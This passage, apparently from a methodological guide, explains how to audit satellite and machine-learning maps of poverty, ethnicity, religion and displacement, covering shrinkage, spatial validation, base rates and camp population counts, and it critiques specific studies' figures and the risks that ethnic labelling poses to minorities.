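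To measure shrinkage, an auditor fits a line through the predictions and the survey values,

prediction ≈ *k* × survey value + *m*.

A slope *k* of 1 means no shrinkage. For a model with the smallest possible squared errors, *k* equals R², so a map with an R² of 0.75 should shrink differences between places by about a quarter. In *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) trained models on Landsat images of about 69,000 DHS clusters in Africa. R² was between 0.74 and 0.76, and the slope averaged 0.79. The average surveyed score was 32.6 out of 100, so the models would typically predict about 15 for a village that scored 10 and about 70 for one that scored 80.

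They want one team to publish a wealth map that many others can use to evaluate aid projects, an aim they call "one map, many trials". Shrinkage would distort those evaluations because it multiplies every difference in wealth by *k*. If *k* were 0.79, a project that raised wealth by 5 points would seem to have raised it by about 4.

The simpler of their two corrections reverses the line. The map's publisher estimates *k* and *m* from surveyed villages left out of the training, then replaces each prediction with (prediction − *m*)/*k*. This restores the differences between groups but also enlarges the random errors. If R² and *k* are both 0.75, the corrected predictions have an R² of only 0.67 for single villages. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud saw a similar trade-off when they tried an older remedy, retraining the model with an extra penalty for errors concentrated in one fifth of the wealth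 distribution. The slope rose to 0.99 and R² fell to between 0.67 and 0.70. A publisher should therefore release both the raw predictions, as the best guess for a single village, and the corrected ones, for comparing groups.

The other correction, named after the statistician Maurice Tweedie, allows the shrinkage to vary with the level of wealth. Let *p*(*y*) be how common wealth level *y* is, and σ² the variance of the model's errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average prediction for villages whose true wealth is *y* is

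*y* + σ² × (slope of log *p* at *y*).

Predictions are too high on the poor side of the distribution, where the slope is positive because villages become more common as wealth rises, and too low on the rich side, where the slope is negative. The correction removes the estimated error. Anyone who reuses the published formula should check its sign, because it adds the slope term and then divides by *k*. With *k* set to 1, as in the paper's tests, adding the term would move predictions closer to the average, but in the reported results they move away from it.

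For the average wealth of local regions, roughly the size of counties, Tweedie's correction raised the slope from 0.83 to 0.90 and cut the average error from 2.67 to 2.39 points. In regions with at least 100 clusters, the slope reached 0.99. The team then took 29 groups of aid projects funded by the World Bank or China. For each group, they compared the wealth of villages in regions that received the projects with that of villages elsewhere, first using survey values and then using predictions. The two estimates of the wealth difference were 0.69 points apart on average with raw predictions and 0.57 points apart with corrected ones.

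The correction did not improve every comparison. For Chinese industry, mining and construction projects, which had only 74 surveyed villages, the surveyed difference was 21.3 points, while the raw predictions gave 23.8 and the corrected ones 24.2. In small samples, the correction can add more noise than it removes. These comparisons only test whether predictions can stand in for survey answers. The differences don't measure what the aid achieved, because donors do not choose locations at random.

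### Errors at the cut-off

Many decisions depend on whether a place falls above or below a threshold. Pettersson, Bailie and their co-authors set one at 20 points on the 100-point index. Their model had an R² of 0.75, but its raw predictions misclassified 20% of the neighbourhoods below the threshold and 13% of those above it. Their figures imply that about 35% of all neighbourhoods were below the threshold, so roughly one in four of those flagged as poor was not.

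The Center for Global Development, a research institute, pointed out that the R² of an early satellite model fell to about 0.1 among places near the global poverty line. Part of that drop is a statistical effect, since places within a narrow band of wealth have less variation to explain. But the drop still matters, because programmes for the poor make most of their difficult choices within that band.

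An auditor should therefore compute both error rates at the cut-off the programme will use, separately for urban and rural places. If the supplier gives a 90% range for each estimate, the auditor should also count how often the survey value falls inside it, first nationally and then in towns, rural areas and the poorest fifth. Pettersson, Bailie and their co-authors can guarantee their ranges only on average over all places, and only if the new places resemble those used to set the ranges. The ranges could therefore contain the survey value 90% of the time nationally but much less often in the poorest villages.

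### Testing in places like those to be mapped

Neighbouring places tend to be similar. If a developer sets aside random villages for testing, most of them will have a training village nearby, and a model can score well just by fitting the neighbours. Holding out whole regions is a harder test. Researchers who make environmental maps have argued for years about which method is right. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) shows that the right choice depends on where the map will be used.

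One study simulated forest biomass in part of the Amazon, so that the true value was known everywhere, and compared each test's estimate of the map's error with the real error. When the training points were scattered at random over the mapped area, random splits gave about the right answer and holding out whole blocks overestimated the error. When the points were clustered, random splits underestimated the error. When the model had to predict a region without any training points, both kinds of split underestimated it. Only a probability sample, meaning test points drawn at random from the whole mapped area with known probabilities, gives an unbiased estimate. In an earlier study, R² for forest biomass in central Africa ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on how the researchers split the data.

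When nobody can collect a new sample, as is common, Linnenbrink and colleagues propose comparing the distances from each place on the map to the nearest training point with the distances from each test point to the nearest training point in its own split. If the first distances are much longer, the test was too easy, and the developer should choose splits that make the two sets of distances match.

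The DHS draws its clusters at random from across a country, so random splits are a fair test of a map that fills the gaps between surveyed villages. Aiken and colleagues chose random splits for this reason. Random splits are a poor test of a map's accuracy in a province that surveyors could not enter, which is often where an agency most wants a map. Few auditors look for this problem, and Ghamisi, Yu and colleagues (2024) note in *Responsible AI for Earth Observation* that work on responsible AI seldom covers it.

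Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, measured how much the choice matters when mapping poverty in Sri Lanka. They mapped the country's smallest administrative units, 13,985 Grama Niladhari divisions, using 2013 call records from two phone companies, map data such as night lights and distance to roads, and features that a neural network extracted from Landsat images. They compared the map with an asset index built from the 2012 census. They scored it for a programme that has money for a quarter of the divisions, so recall is the share of the poorest quarter in the census that the model also places in its poorest quarter.

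Recall was 0.870 with random splits and 0.829 when the researchers held out whole Divisional Secretariat Divisions (larger units, called districts below, of which Sri Lanka has 331). Recall varied far more when they held out one province at a time. It was 0.94 in the Western Province, 0.58 in Uva and 0.46 in the Northern Province, which the civil war affected badly. Choosing at random would give 0.25. An agency planning to work in the north could not have learned of the poor performance there from either national figure.

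Even the stricter national figure may be too high. Algama and colleagues could not determine whether the network that produced the image features had been trained on labels from the districts used for testing. An auditor should ask whether the developer retrained every component for each split, including that network.

They also checked how the model did in poor places surrounded by richer ones, and the reverse. Its average error was 10.8% higher in the third of divisions that differed most from their eight nearest neighbours than in the third that differed least. Adding inputs that described how each division differed from its surroundings barely changed this.

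### Comparing the map with simpler ones

A complex map should outperform a simple one. In the Sri Lankan study, the model had a recall of 0.83 at the same 25% budget, while ranking divisions from darkest to brightest at night, using data anyone can download, had a recall of 0.45.

The comparison may still make the model look better than it is, because night lights are a weak baseline. Algama's team also tried ranking the most densely populated divisions as the poorest, and recall was 0.016, far worse than chance. Hardly any of the densest quarter of divisions belonged to the poorest quarter. They did not test the opposite rule, ranking the most sparsely populated divisions as the poorest, which might well have beaten night lights. All 1,925 divisions labelled poor in the training data were rural. An auditor should therefore check how much a map improves on the rule "rural and thinly populated",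 which needs no model.

The list of inputs is also worth reading carefully. In Sri Lanka, the data labelled "remote sensing" included population counts, estimated births and pregnancies, and a map of ethnic groups. A buyer who assumed that such a map came from images alone would not know that ethnicity might be influencing the scores. Algama and her co-authors recommend that any use of such features be clearly justified and audited for discrimination.

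An older alternative to wealth maps is small area estimation, in which statisticians combine a household survey with a census to estimate poverty in places the survey barely covered. Corral, Henderson and Segovia, in *Poverty Mapping in the Age of Machine Learning*, compared the two using a large Mexican survey from 2015, which they treated as a census so they knew the "true" poverty rate of every municipality. They drew 500 samples from it and made maps from each. Machine learning rivalled the older method when it had good inputs, such as municipal averages from the census. With public geographic data alone, which is closest to what most wealth maps use, it did poorly against the true rates and was no better at choosing whom to help.

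In the World Bank's *Can machine learning help us create a better poverty map?*, the same authors explain why the usual scores did not reveal this. Survey estimates for small areas are noisy, so how closely a map matches them is a poor guide to its accuracy. They add that the usual scores overlook systematic error, which is true of r² but not of R². Papers often do not make clear which of the two they report, so an auditor should also compute the average error, with its sign.

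### Assets or consumption

A model can pass all these tests against an asset index and still miss the people a programme is meant to reach, because many programmes define poverty by consumption. Algama and colleagues compared their asset index with official estimates of consumption poverty for Sri Lanka's 331 districts and found a rank correlation of 0.649. Of the 25 districts poorest by consumption, 17 were also among the 25 poorest by assets. The consumption estimates draw partly on the same census as the asset index, so fully independent measures might agree less.

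The study also reports that the model found 86% of the 25 districts poorest by assets, which is 21 or 22 of them. Combining the two figures could be misleading. Suppose the model's list of 25 contains 21 of these districts and 4 others.

- At worst, the 4 asset-poor districts that the model missed are all poor by consumption too, and the 4 it chose instead are not. The model then finds 17 − 4 = 13 of the 25 districts poorest by consumption.
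- At best, the 4 that it missed are not poor by consumption, and the 4 it chose instead are. The model then finds 17 + 4 = 21.

The two figures would therefore allow anything from about 13 to 21 out of 25, or from about half to more than four fifths.

Even this wide range holds only if both figures describe the same 25 districts, and apparently they do not. The 17 out of 25 comes from all 331 districts. The 86% is an average over 1,000 tests, each of which held out about 66 districts and seems to have ranked only those. Finding the poorest 25 of 66 districts is much easier than finding the poorest 25 of 331, since random choice would find 38% of them in the first case and 8% in the second. If the model found only 15 of the 25 nationwide, the possible range would widen to between 7 and 23. Algama and her co-authors warn against combining their recall figures with the 17 out of 25.

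A researcher could settle the question by ranking all 331 districts with the model, using predictions from runs that left each district out, and comparing that ranking with the consumption estimates. This would need no new fieldwork, because the estimates already exist, but the study does not report it. A programme that helps families who cannot buy enough food needs this comparison, but one that extends electricity or piped water may be better served by the asset index, which records whether homes have them.

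## Judging claims to infer ethnicity, race or religion

The Sri Lankan poverty map used a map of ethnic groups as one of its inputs. Other researchers have done the reverse, estimating ethnicity, race or religion from images. None of the three is visible in an image. Ethnicity, for example, depends on descent, language, shared history and how people describe themselves, and censuses record it by asking people. Neighbours from different groups can have identical roofs. A model can only use proxies, such as the style of a house, the shops on a street, a place of worship, parked cars or the hours when lights are on. These proxies work only where groups live apart and their surroundings or habits differ visibly.

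### Why such inferences depend on segregation

If a group makes up 30% of a city's population and 30% of every neighbourhood, even a perfect model of neighbourhoods can't help identify its members. If the group instead makes up 90% of residents in a quarter of the neighbourhoods and 10% in the rest, the average is still 30%. But someone who could tell the two kinds of neighbourhood apart, and assumed that everyone in the first kind belonged to the group, would be correct for 90% of those residents and would find 75% of the group.

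One common measure of segregation is the variance ratio,

*S* = (variance of the group's share across neighbourhoods) / *p*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the group's share of the whole city. *S* is 0 if every neighbourhood has the same mix and 1 if no neighbourhood is mixed. In the second city above it is 0.12/0.21, or 0.57. As with household wealth, a model's R² shrinks in the step from neighbourhoods to individuals, here by the factor *S* if the neighbourhoods are of equal size. An R² of 0.47 for neighbourhoods would become 0.27 for individuals in that city, and 0.02 in a city where *S* is 0.05.

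Inferring ethnicity, race or religion from images requires residential segregation, but segregation alone isn't enough. If a housing agency built the same blocks all over a city, two neighbourhoods with entirely different residents can look alike from above. Proxies can also remain after the people they indicated have left. A church or mosque shows that a congregation once built there, but its members may have moved away or may travel from elsewhere.

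There is little direct evidence on how much accuracy rises with segregation, and the closest test concerns income groups. *Perceiving exposure segregation with open urban imagery* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used satellite and street images of 10,030 communities in 31 US cities to estimate how little people of different incomes mix in their daily movements. The estimates had a correlation of 0.77 with a measure based on phone locations. Communities with high fences or housing-only areas tended to be more segregated, and those with open public spaces less so. The estimates also tended to be more accurate in more segregated cities, with a correlation of 0.44. The paper gives a p-value of 0.142, which would make chance a plausible explanation, but a correlation of 0.44 across 31 cities should give a p-value of about 0.014. Either the printed figure is missing a zero or the comparison covered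 only a dozen or so cities.

### Estimating race, income and votes from parked cars

Gebru, Krause and colleagues (2017), in *Using Deep Learning and Google Street View to Estimate the Demographic Makeup*, used cars as their proxy. They collected 50 million Street View images of 200 US cities, most of them in 2013, and worked in four steps:

1. A detector found 22 million vehicles in the images, about a third of all vehicles in those cities.
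2. A neural network sorted each vehicle into one of 2,657 types. It got the exact type right only 33% of the time, but it got the make right 66% of the time and distinguished American from foreign cars 88% of the time.
3. For each city, zip code and voting precinct, the team computed 88 numbers, such as the average price of the cars and the share of each make.
4. They fitted simple regressions from these numbers to census figures on race, education and income, and to votes in the 2008 presidential election.

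The researchers trained the models on places in counties whose names begin with A, B or C, which included 35 of the cities, and tested them on the other 165 cities. The table gives the correlations (r) between estimates and reference figures. The zip-code figure for income comes from a companion paper, *Fine-Grained Car Detection for Visual Census Estimation* (2017).

| Attribute | r across cities | r at a finer scale |
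|---|---|---|
| Share of residents who are Asian | 0.87 | 0.77 (Seattle zip codes) |
| Share who are Black | 0.81 | 0.58 (Seattle zip codes) |
| Share who are White | 0.77 | 0.84 (Seattle zip codes) |
| Median household income | 0.82 | 0.70 (zip codes in the test set) |
| Vote for Barack Obama in 2008 | 0.73 | 0.57 (precincts) |

These are real signals, and a large population cannot inflate the correlations because the targets are shares. But a correlation of 0.58 means that the estimates accounted for only about a third of the variation in the Black share between Seattle's zip codes (r² = 0.34). A few unusual cities can also raise a correlation across cities. The sample included the two largest cities in each state, so it included Honolulu, where more than half of residents are of Asian descent.

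Splitting the counties alphabetically meant that no county was in both the training and test sets, but neighbouring counties could be in different sets. Alameda County, which contains Oakland, was in the training set, and San Francisco, across the bay, was in the test set. As with random splits of villages, the results are therefore weaker evidence of how well the method would work in a region with no surveyed places.

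The proxies show how loosely cars relate to race. Hondas and Toyotas most strongly indicated an Asian neighbourhood. Chryslers, Buicks and Oldsmobiles indicated a Black one, and pickup trucks, Volkswagens and Aston Martins indicated a White one. General Motors stopped making Oldsmobiles in 2004, so every one in the 2013 images was at least nine years old. A model that responds to them is partly responding to the age of the cars, and so to income. These links also depend on the country and the decade, so a model fitted to cars in the United States in 2013 would be of little use in Lagos, or in the United States in 2026.

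Some of the voting results are no better than a simple guess. In Gilbert, Arizona, the model classified 58 of 60 precincts correctly, but only two were Democratic, so calling every precinct Republican would also have scored 58. The paper also reports that a city with more sedans than pickups had an 88% chance of having voted Democratic. That figure is impressive only if far fewer than 88% of all the cities studied, which are among the country's largest, voted Democratic.

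### Later tests on neighbourhoods

Most later work on street and satellite images has not tried to predict race. *Urban visual intelligence* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extracted features such as trees, pavements and windows from 27 million street images of seven US metropolitan areas. It predicted poverty, crime, health and travel, with the share of non-White residents, taken from survey data, as an input. Adding the street features to data on location, population, age and race raised R² by 5 to 25 percentage points. For cancer and diabetes, the survey data alone predicted better than the images did.

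Fan's use of race as an input points to a problem with inferring it from images. There is little need for such estimates where a census records race, and nobody can check them where no census does, as in France.

Hendrix, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the strictest recent test in *Geospatial Foundation Models Capture Health-Relevant Dimensions of Place*. They used embeddings from six satellite models to predict census variables for 82,646 US census tracts, which have about 4,000 residents each. They held out ten whole states, so no test tract had a neighbour from its own state in the training data.

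| Tract variable | Lowest R² of the six models | Highest R² |
|---|---|---|
| Share of homes rented | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Share of residents from a racial or ethnic minority | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Median family income | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share below the poverty line | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Share who speak English less than very well | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The models predicted the minority share better than income or poverty, which is a concern for anyone who publishes embeddings assuming they contain only land cover. But the minority share combines all minorities into one number, so predicting it does not identify any particular group. The models could barely predict the share of people with limited English, which comes closer to identifying language communities.

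Part of the score for the minority share may also reflect differences between regions. The test states included California, where minorities together make up a majority, and Vermont and New Hampshire, where they are few. A model that links northern forest with White residents would gain accuracy without detecting any differences between neighbourhoods. An auditor can test for this by computing R² separately within each metropolitan area.

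Hendrix and colleagues also use three groups of neighbourhoods in Washington, DC, to show how neighbourhood differences can appear in an embedding. Two of the groups had similar poverty rates, 21% and 24%, but 84% of residents were non-White in the first and 36% in the second. The second group surrounds George Washington University, and 60% of its households had no car. A model that distinguished these two groups might well be responding to the buildings of a campus district. Hendrix and colleagues cannot explain which visible features their models use.

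### An R² of 0.80 for US counties

*Demographics-Informed Neural Network for Multi-Modal Spatiotemporal forecasting of Urban Growth* (Denteh, Danyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that estimated 25 demographic variables for US counties from Landsat images with an overall R² of 0.799. R² was 0.837 for the White population and 0.730 for the Black population. By comparison, *What Can Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning Measure?* (Proctor, Carleton and colleagues, 2025) found that satellite images alone predict about half of the variation in ground measurements on average.

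The first check is whether the race variables are shares or counts. The paper does not state this for each variable, but it lists "race white alone" and "race black alone" next to total population, total male and total female, which are counts. If the race variables are counts too, a model can score well by estimating a county's total population. The table below illustrates this with five invented counties and a guess that 66% of every county's residents are White.

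| Population | White share | White residents | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 80% | 56,000 | 46,200 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 50,000 | 66,000 |
| 200,000 | 70% | 140,000 | 132,000 |
| 500,000 | 60% | 300,000 | 330,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 70% | 700,000 | 660,000 |

The guess uses no information about race, yet its R² for the number of White residents is 0.99. Its R² for the White share is 0.

The reported R² was 0.935 for total population, 0.934 for men and women, 0.837 for White residents and 0.730 for Black residents. This is the order one would expect if the network estimated population size, because the number of White residents follows a county's total population more closely than the number of Black residents does. Denteh and colleagues instead suggest that segregated Black neighbourhoods may have a more complex internal layout. One image per county, with pixels about 40 metres wide, is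 weak evidence for that.

The paper's results on commuting show a similar pattern. It reports an R² of 0.805 for the number of commuters who cycle in each county. In *Earth Embeddings Reveal Diverse Urban Signals from Space*, Gong, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) predicted the share of commuters who cycle in neighbourhoods of six US metropolitan areas, and their best R² was 0.16. The studies also differ in geographic scale, but a headcount of cyclists is much easier to predict than a share.

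The second check is whether the same counties appear in both the training and the test data. The dataset has 9,075 rows, covering 825 counties in each of 11 years. Denteh and colleagues describe the changes in the images from year to year as nearly imperceptible, and total population typically changed by less than 2% a year. They do not say in the paper how they chose the test rows. If they set aside a random 20%, a county in the test set would on average have eight of its other ten years in the training set, and the chance that it had none would be about one in ten million. The network could then score well by matching a test image to a nearly identical training image of the same county and reusing the census figures paired with it. Setting aside the latest years would not help, because every county would still be in the training data. Only holding out whole counties, or better, whole states,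 would test whether the network can estimate the population of a place outside its training data.

Two more details reduce confidence in the result. Each image covers 100 square kilometres around the county's centre point, while a typical US county covers more than 1,000, so the image may miss the county's main town. The census data also seem to contain errors. The paper's chart shows the 30-to-34 age group changing by 85% to 131% on average from one year to the next. The dataset includes only counties with at least 65,000 residents, and an age group could not really change that fast in most of them.

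The network may still have detected something about race. Denteh and colleagues could find out by dividing each race variable by total population, holding out whole counties, and reporting how well a model does with population alone. Until then, 0.80 is not evidence that satellites can detect a county's racial makeup, and the 0.37 to 0.47 for tracts in unseen states is the better guide.

### Night lights during Ramadan

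The best-known signal of religion is the brightening of cities during Ramadan, when Muslims fast by day and move meals, prayers and shopping into the night. According to NASA's *The Lights of Ramadan and Eid al-Fitr*, scientists led by Miguel Román at NASA noticed it in 2012 while checking the quality of images of Cairo, and first suspected an error in the data. The peaks recurred in 2013 and 2014, moving earlier each summer with the Islamic calendar, so faulty equipment was an unlikely cause.

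Riyadh and Jeddah were 60% to 100% brighter during Ramadan, but Turkish cities brightened far less. Parts of Syria, Iraq and Lebanon stayed the same or became darker, perhaps because of war or failing power grids. Román and his colleague Eleanor Stokes then compared Cairo's neighbourhoods, using records of voting, sanitation and literacy. Some of the poorest and most devout districts did not brighten much during Ramadan. They brightened sharply only at Eid al-Fitr, the festival that ends Ramadan, when every group of neighbourhoods brightened.

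A model that treated brightening as a sign of Muslim observance would therefore have mislabelled some of Cairo's most devout districts. A district can stay dark because its people are poor, because the power is off, because they have fled, because they keep the fast quietly or because they are not Muslim. Images of night lights cannot distinguish these causes, even in a longer series.

Brighter lights don't identify religion either. NASA found that US cities were 20% to 50% brighter between late November and New Year's Day, and that most urban communities brightened despite their ethnic and religious diversity. The increase was larger in suburbs than in city centres, which Stokes attributed to yards and single-family homes.

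In *Devotion at the Sub-National Level*, Ciftci, Robbins and Zaytseva compared lights during Ramadan with surveyed religiosity across Egypt's governorates (roughly, provinces). The surveys asked about prayer, reading or listening to the Qur'an, and how religious people considered themselves. The lights changed by less than 10%. The change correlated strongly with religiosity up to a point, but the relationship turned negative among the governorates that brightened most. Ciftci and her colleagues suspect that tourism, poverty, the Christian population or a few unusual governorates may be responsible.

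The researchers used the night lights to check the surveys and concluded that the surveys are broadly sound. The same correlation cannot also serve as independent proof that the lights measure devotion. It may also not hold at a smaller scale, since some of the most devout districts in Cairo stayed dark. According to *Tracking COVID-19 urban activity changes in the Middle East from nighttime lights*, the satellite passes at around 1:30 in the morning, hours after the meal that breaks the fast. It therefore records the lights of people who are still awake, and many people stay up late during Ramadan.

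### When most of the labels are wrong

Suppose that 5% of 10,000 settlements belong to a minority, and a classifier correctly flags 80% of those settlements but wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority settlements | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Other settlements | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,350 flagged settlements, 400 belong to the group, a precision of 30%. The usual measures, AUC and accuracy, don't reflect this low precision. If the classifier's scores for settlements inside and outside the group follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC is about 0.93, which many papers would call excellent. The classifier labels 89.5% of all settlements correctly, but flagging none of them would label 95% correctly.

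In general,

precision = *b* × recall / (*b* × recall + (1 − *b*) × false-alarm rate),

where *b* is the base rate. With the same classifier, precision is 67% if the group has 20% of the settlements, and about 7% if it has 1%. To reach 90% in the 5% case without losing recall, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to under 0.5%.

The false alarms are also unlikely to be random. They fall on places that resemble the group's settlements, often those of poor neighbours with similar houses. A related test shows how strongly models can rely on such associations. *GeoBiaset* (2026) examined seven models that predict where a photo was taken, and inserted a person into each photo without changing the background. The share of photos that GeoCLIP, a specialised model, placed on the correct continent fell from 82% to 55%. The specialised models predicted the region associated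 with the person's apparent race in more than 28% of cases, and the general models did so in 16% to 24%, even though the background still contained the correct clues.

The harm a wrong label causes depends on how people use it. If a militia attacks the flagged settlements, or a ministry withholds permits from them, the 950 wrongly flagged settlements suffer the same harm as the 400 correctly flagged. The 100 settlements the classifier missed can also be harmed, for instance if a government uses the map to decide where to fund schools in the minority's language, or to deny that the group lives in a disputed valley.

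Such a map can still help a persecutor despite its low precision. It flags 13.5% of all settlements, and these include 80% of the group's, so the persecutor has only about a seventh of the settlements to search. Because 70% of the flagged settlements are not the group's, an agency that wants to protect the group can't responsibly act on the list, but someone who does not care about harming bystanders can. Raising precision would spare some bystanders but give the persecutor a better list.

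Even where no law bans inferring race, there is usually a safer way to achieve a legitimate purpose. To find out whether an aid programme overlooks an ethnic group, for example, its managers can ask a sample of people which group they belong to and publish only the totals. By contrast, residents have no say when a map labels their settlement by ethnicity. They rarely learn of the label, and if it is wrong, they have no recorded answer of their own to point to.

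## Estimating displacement and the destruction of settlements

Satellite images may show signs of displacement both in the places people leave and in the places they reach. Burnt houses, darkened streets, missing cars and untended fields suggest that residents have gone, and rows of new tents suggest that people have arrived. Images of a wrecked village don't show how many people fled. The population of a camp can be estimated by counting shelters, but the estimate depends heavily on how many people sleep in each one, which the images don't show.

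### Signs that people have left

Fire leaves the clearest trace of destruction, turning a thatched hut into a patch of ash. Analysts can count the destroyed huts in images with a resolution finer than one metre. Coarser images show only larger fires, such as the burning of a whole village, which darkens many pixels. A single hut five metres across covers about 20 square metres, or 2% of a Landsat pixel, so burning it barely changes the pixel. Heat sensors on other satellites can also detect the flames if they pass over while the fire is burning.

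Much of the early work concerned Darfur, in western Sudan, where government forces and allied militias burned villages from 2003 onwards. *Humanitarian applications of machine learning with remote-sensing data* (Quinn, Nyhan and colleagues, 2018) cites several studies that used satellite fire detections and Landsat images to find burnt villages, and a later one that looked for destroyed dwellings in sharper images. The review gives no error rates for these studies. Measuring them requires an independent record of which villages burned and when, and researchers turned to satellites largely because such records were missing. False alarms are likely because people in the region burn grass and stubble in the dry season.

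Witnesses can supply some of the information missing from images. Human Rights Watch (2025) published an image of burnt homes in Mathiang, South Sudan, taken two weeks after an attack in March 2025, and witnesses confirmed the location of a long burn scar visible in it. The Satellite Sentinel Project's *A Satellite Snapshot of South Sudan's War* compared images of the town of Mayom from December 2013 and January 2014 and found that many huts had been destroyed. The images did not show whether the people had gone too, but a resident reported that they had, calling Mayom a "ghost town".

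Even a perfect count of burnt huts is a poor measure of how many people fled. If 1,000 people live in 200 huts, five to a hut, and 80 huts burn, 400 people lose their homes. The number who flee could be anywhere from zero, if neighbours take in all 400, to 1,000, if everyone leaves. If most residents had already left during an earlier siege, the fire itself would displace hardly anyone.

Night-light images cover larger areas. Quinn and colleagues describe a 2014 study of Syria that found an R² of 0.52 between the light that districts lost and their numbers of displaced people. If both figures were totals, district size may explain part of that correlation, as with the headcounts for US counties. As in the Ramadan images, a district may also be dark only because it lost electricity.

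Cars are a useful sign of displacement only where residents own them. An untended field can take months to look different from neighbouring fields, and drought or a shortage of seed can also leave soil bare.

### Counting the people in a camp

An analyst can estimate the population of a new camp in four steps.

1. Obtain a recent image in which single shelters are visible. With 50-centimetre pixels, a shelter three metres wide is six pixels across.
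2. Mark the shelters, by hand or with software. Suppose that the software flags 9,000.
3. Correct for mistakes. The analyst picks small squares of the camp at random, marks every shelter in them by eye and compares the result with the software's. If 80% of the flagged objects are shelters (precision) and the software found 72% of the shelters (recall), the camp has about 9,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.72 = 10,000 shelters.
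4. Multiply by the average number of people per shelter, counting empty shelters as zero. At 5 people per shelter, the camp holds 50,000.

Suppose that the shelter count is right give or take 10%, and the number of people per shelter give or take 20%. If the two errors are unrelated, they combine as

√(0.10² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.22,

so the estimate is 50,000 give or take about 22%, or roughly 39,000 to 61,000. Adding the two percentages would overstate the usual error, because too many shelters will sometimes coincide with too few people in each. When both errors go the same way, the result is worse: 11,000 shelters with 6 people each make 66,000.

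A perfect shelter count would reduce the total error only from 22% to 20%, because most of the error comes from the estimate of people per shelter. Visiting 100 shelters chosen at random to count their occupants would help far more. If the number of occupants typically differs from the average by 2.5, the mean of 100 shelters will typically be off by 0.25, or 5%, and the total error falls to about 11%. An agency that can send anyone into the camp should therefore spend its first day asking how many people sleep in each of these shelters, before it pays for a better detector.

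As with village wealth, change is harder to measure than the level at a single time. If a camp grows from 10,000 shelters to 12,000 and each count has an independent error of 10%, the estimated growth of 2,000 has an error of about 1,600. Using the same method on both images helps, because some of the mistakes will be the same in both and cancel out.

### How accurate the estimates have been

Checchi, Stewart and colleagues (2013), in *Validity and feasibility of a satellite imagery-based method for rapid estimation*, tested the method at 11 sites in seven countries. Nine were camps and two were urban neighbourhoods that housed both residents and displaced people. For almost every site, two analysts independently counted structures by eye. The team multiplied the average of the two counts by published figures for the number of people per structure, then compared the result with a registration,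 census or careful survey.

| Site | Structures counted | People per structure | Estimate | Reference | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kakuma, Kenya | 16,690 | 5.3 | 88,457 | 90,457 | −2% |
| Bairro Esturro, Mozambique | 1,419 | 6.3 | 8,940 | 9,523 | −6% |
| Farchana, Chad | 3,824 | 6.0 | 22,944 | 19,070 | +20% |
| Bambu, DR Congo | 1,441 | 5.3 | 7,637 | 5,871 | +30% |
| Mugunga III, DR Congo | 553 | 5.4 | 2,986 | 1,969 | +52% |
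| Sherkole, Ethiopia | 2,695 | 3.1 | 8,355 | 13,958 | −40% |
| Champs-de-Mars, Haiti | 2,361 | 5.3 | 12,513 | 23,214 | −46% |

Four of the 11 estimates were within 10% of the reference, but the median error was 30%, and six estimates had errors above the 22% in the worked example. The abstract says the estimates for Sherkole and the two Haitian sites were too high, but the figures in the paper show that they were too low.

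The causes of error differed from site to site. In Sherkole, the only available report gave an implausible 3.1 people per structure. With 5 people per structure, the estimate would have been within 4% of the reference. In Champs-de-Mars, a tent camp in Port-au-Prince, the analysts found about half of the 4,542 shelters that census teams had counted on the ground, because tarpaulins touched one another and trees hid some shelters. The estimate for Bairro Esturro was close to the reference partly by luck. The analysts counted fewer structures than the 1,685 found in a ground survey and assumed more people in each than the survey's 5.3, and the two errors nearly cancelled.

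Figures for people per shelter are scarce. Of the 38 reports that Checchi's team used, only five gave the number of people per structure directly. Most gave household size, which is a different number when a family has two huts or two families share one. Finding the reports took nearly half of the working time. Population can also be estimated from roof area, but *Census-independent population mapping in northern Nigeria* describes a test in Bo, Sierra Leone, in which people per building predicted population better. Checchi and colleagues considered errors of up to 30% tolerable for the first plans for food, water and vaccination when nobody can count people on the ground, but probably unacceptable once agencies can.

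An experienced analyst can take days to count the structures in one large settlement by eye. Quinn and colleagues, working with the UN's satellite analysis programme, UNOSAT, tested a neural network on 13 sets of images from South Sudan, Iraq and Nigeria, in which they had outlined 87,137 structures by hand. For each settlement they used a network trained on the others, as an agency might when a new camp appears. They scored the network by average precision, which averages precision over different levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. The mean was 0.75. The score was 0.93 at K-18, a camp in Iraq, and 0.39 at Wau in South Sudan, where more than 5,000 structures stood on 0.13 square kilometres. Retraining the network on half of each settlement raised the mean only to 0.78. The team concluded that software should assist analysts and that full automation was not yet practical in most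 cases.

The Rohingya camps in Bangladesh are a harder and more recent test. More than 1.1 million people who fled Myanmar, or whose families did, live there on 24 square kilometres. In *Mapping Reduced Accessibility to WASH Facilities in Rohingya Refugee Camps*, Ahn, Suh and colleagues (2025) mapped shelters in images from 2017 to 2025. They had hand-drawn outlines for only some of the images, so for the others they trained on shelters that a network had proposed and the Segment Anything Model, a general tool for outlining objects, had cleaned up. Precision was 75.8% and recall 77.0%, compared with 65.2% and 79.1% for the type of network used in earlier studies of refugee camps.

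These scores measure the area of shelter that the software found, so they don't give the error of a shelter count. Software that merges two neighbouring huts into one outline loses little area but miscounts the huts. The total area that software marks equals the true area times the ratio of recall to precision. That ratio is 1.02 for the new method and 1.21 for the older one, so the new method overestimates total area by 2% and the older one by 21%. The new method's total is more accurate than its scores suggest because its misses and false alarms almost cancel over the whole test area, though they may not cancel within a single camp.

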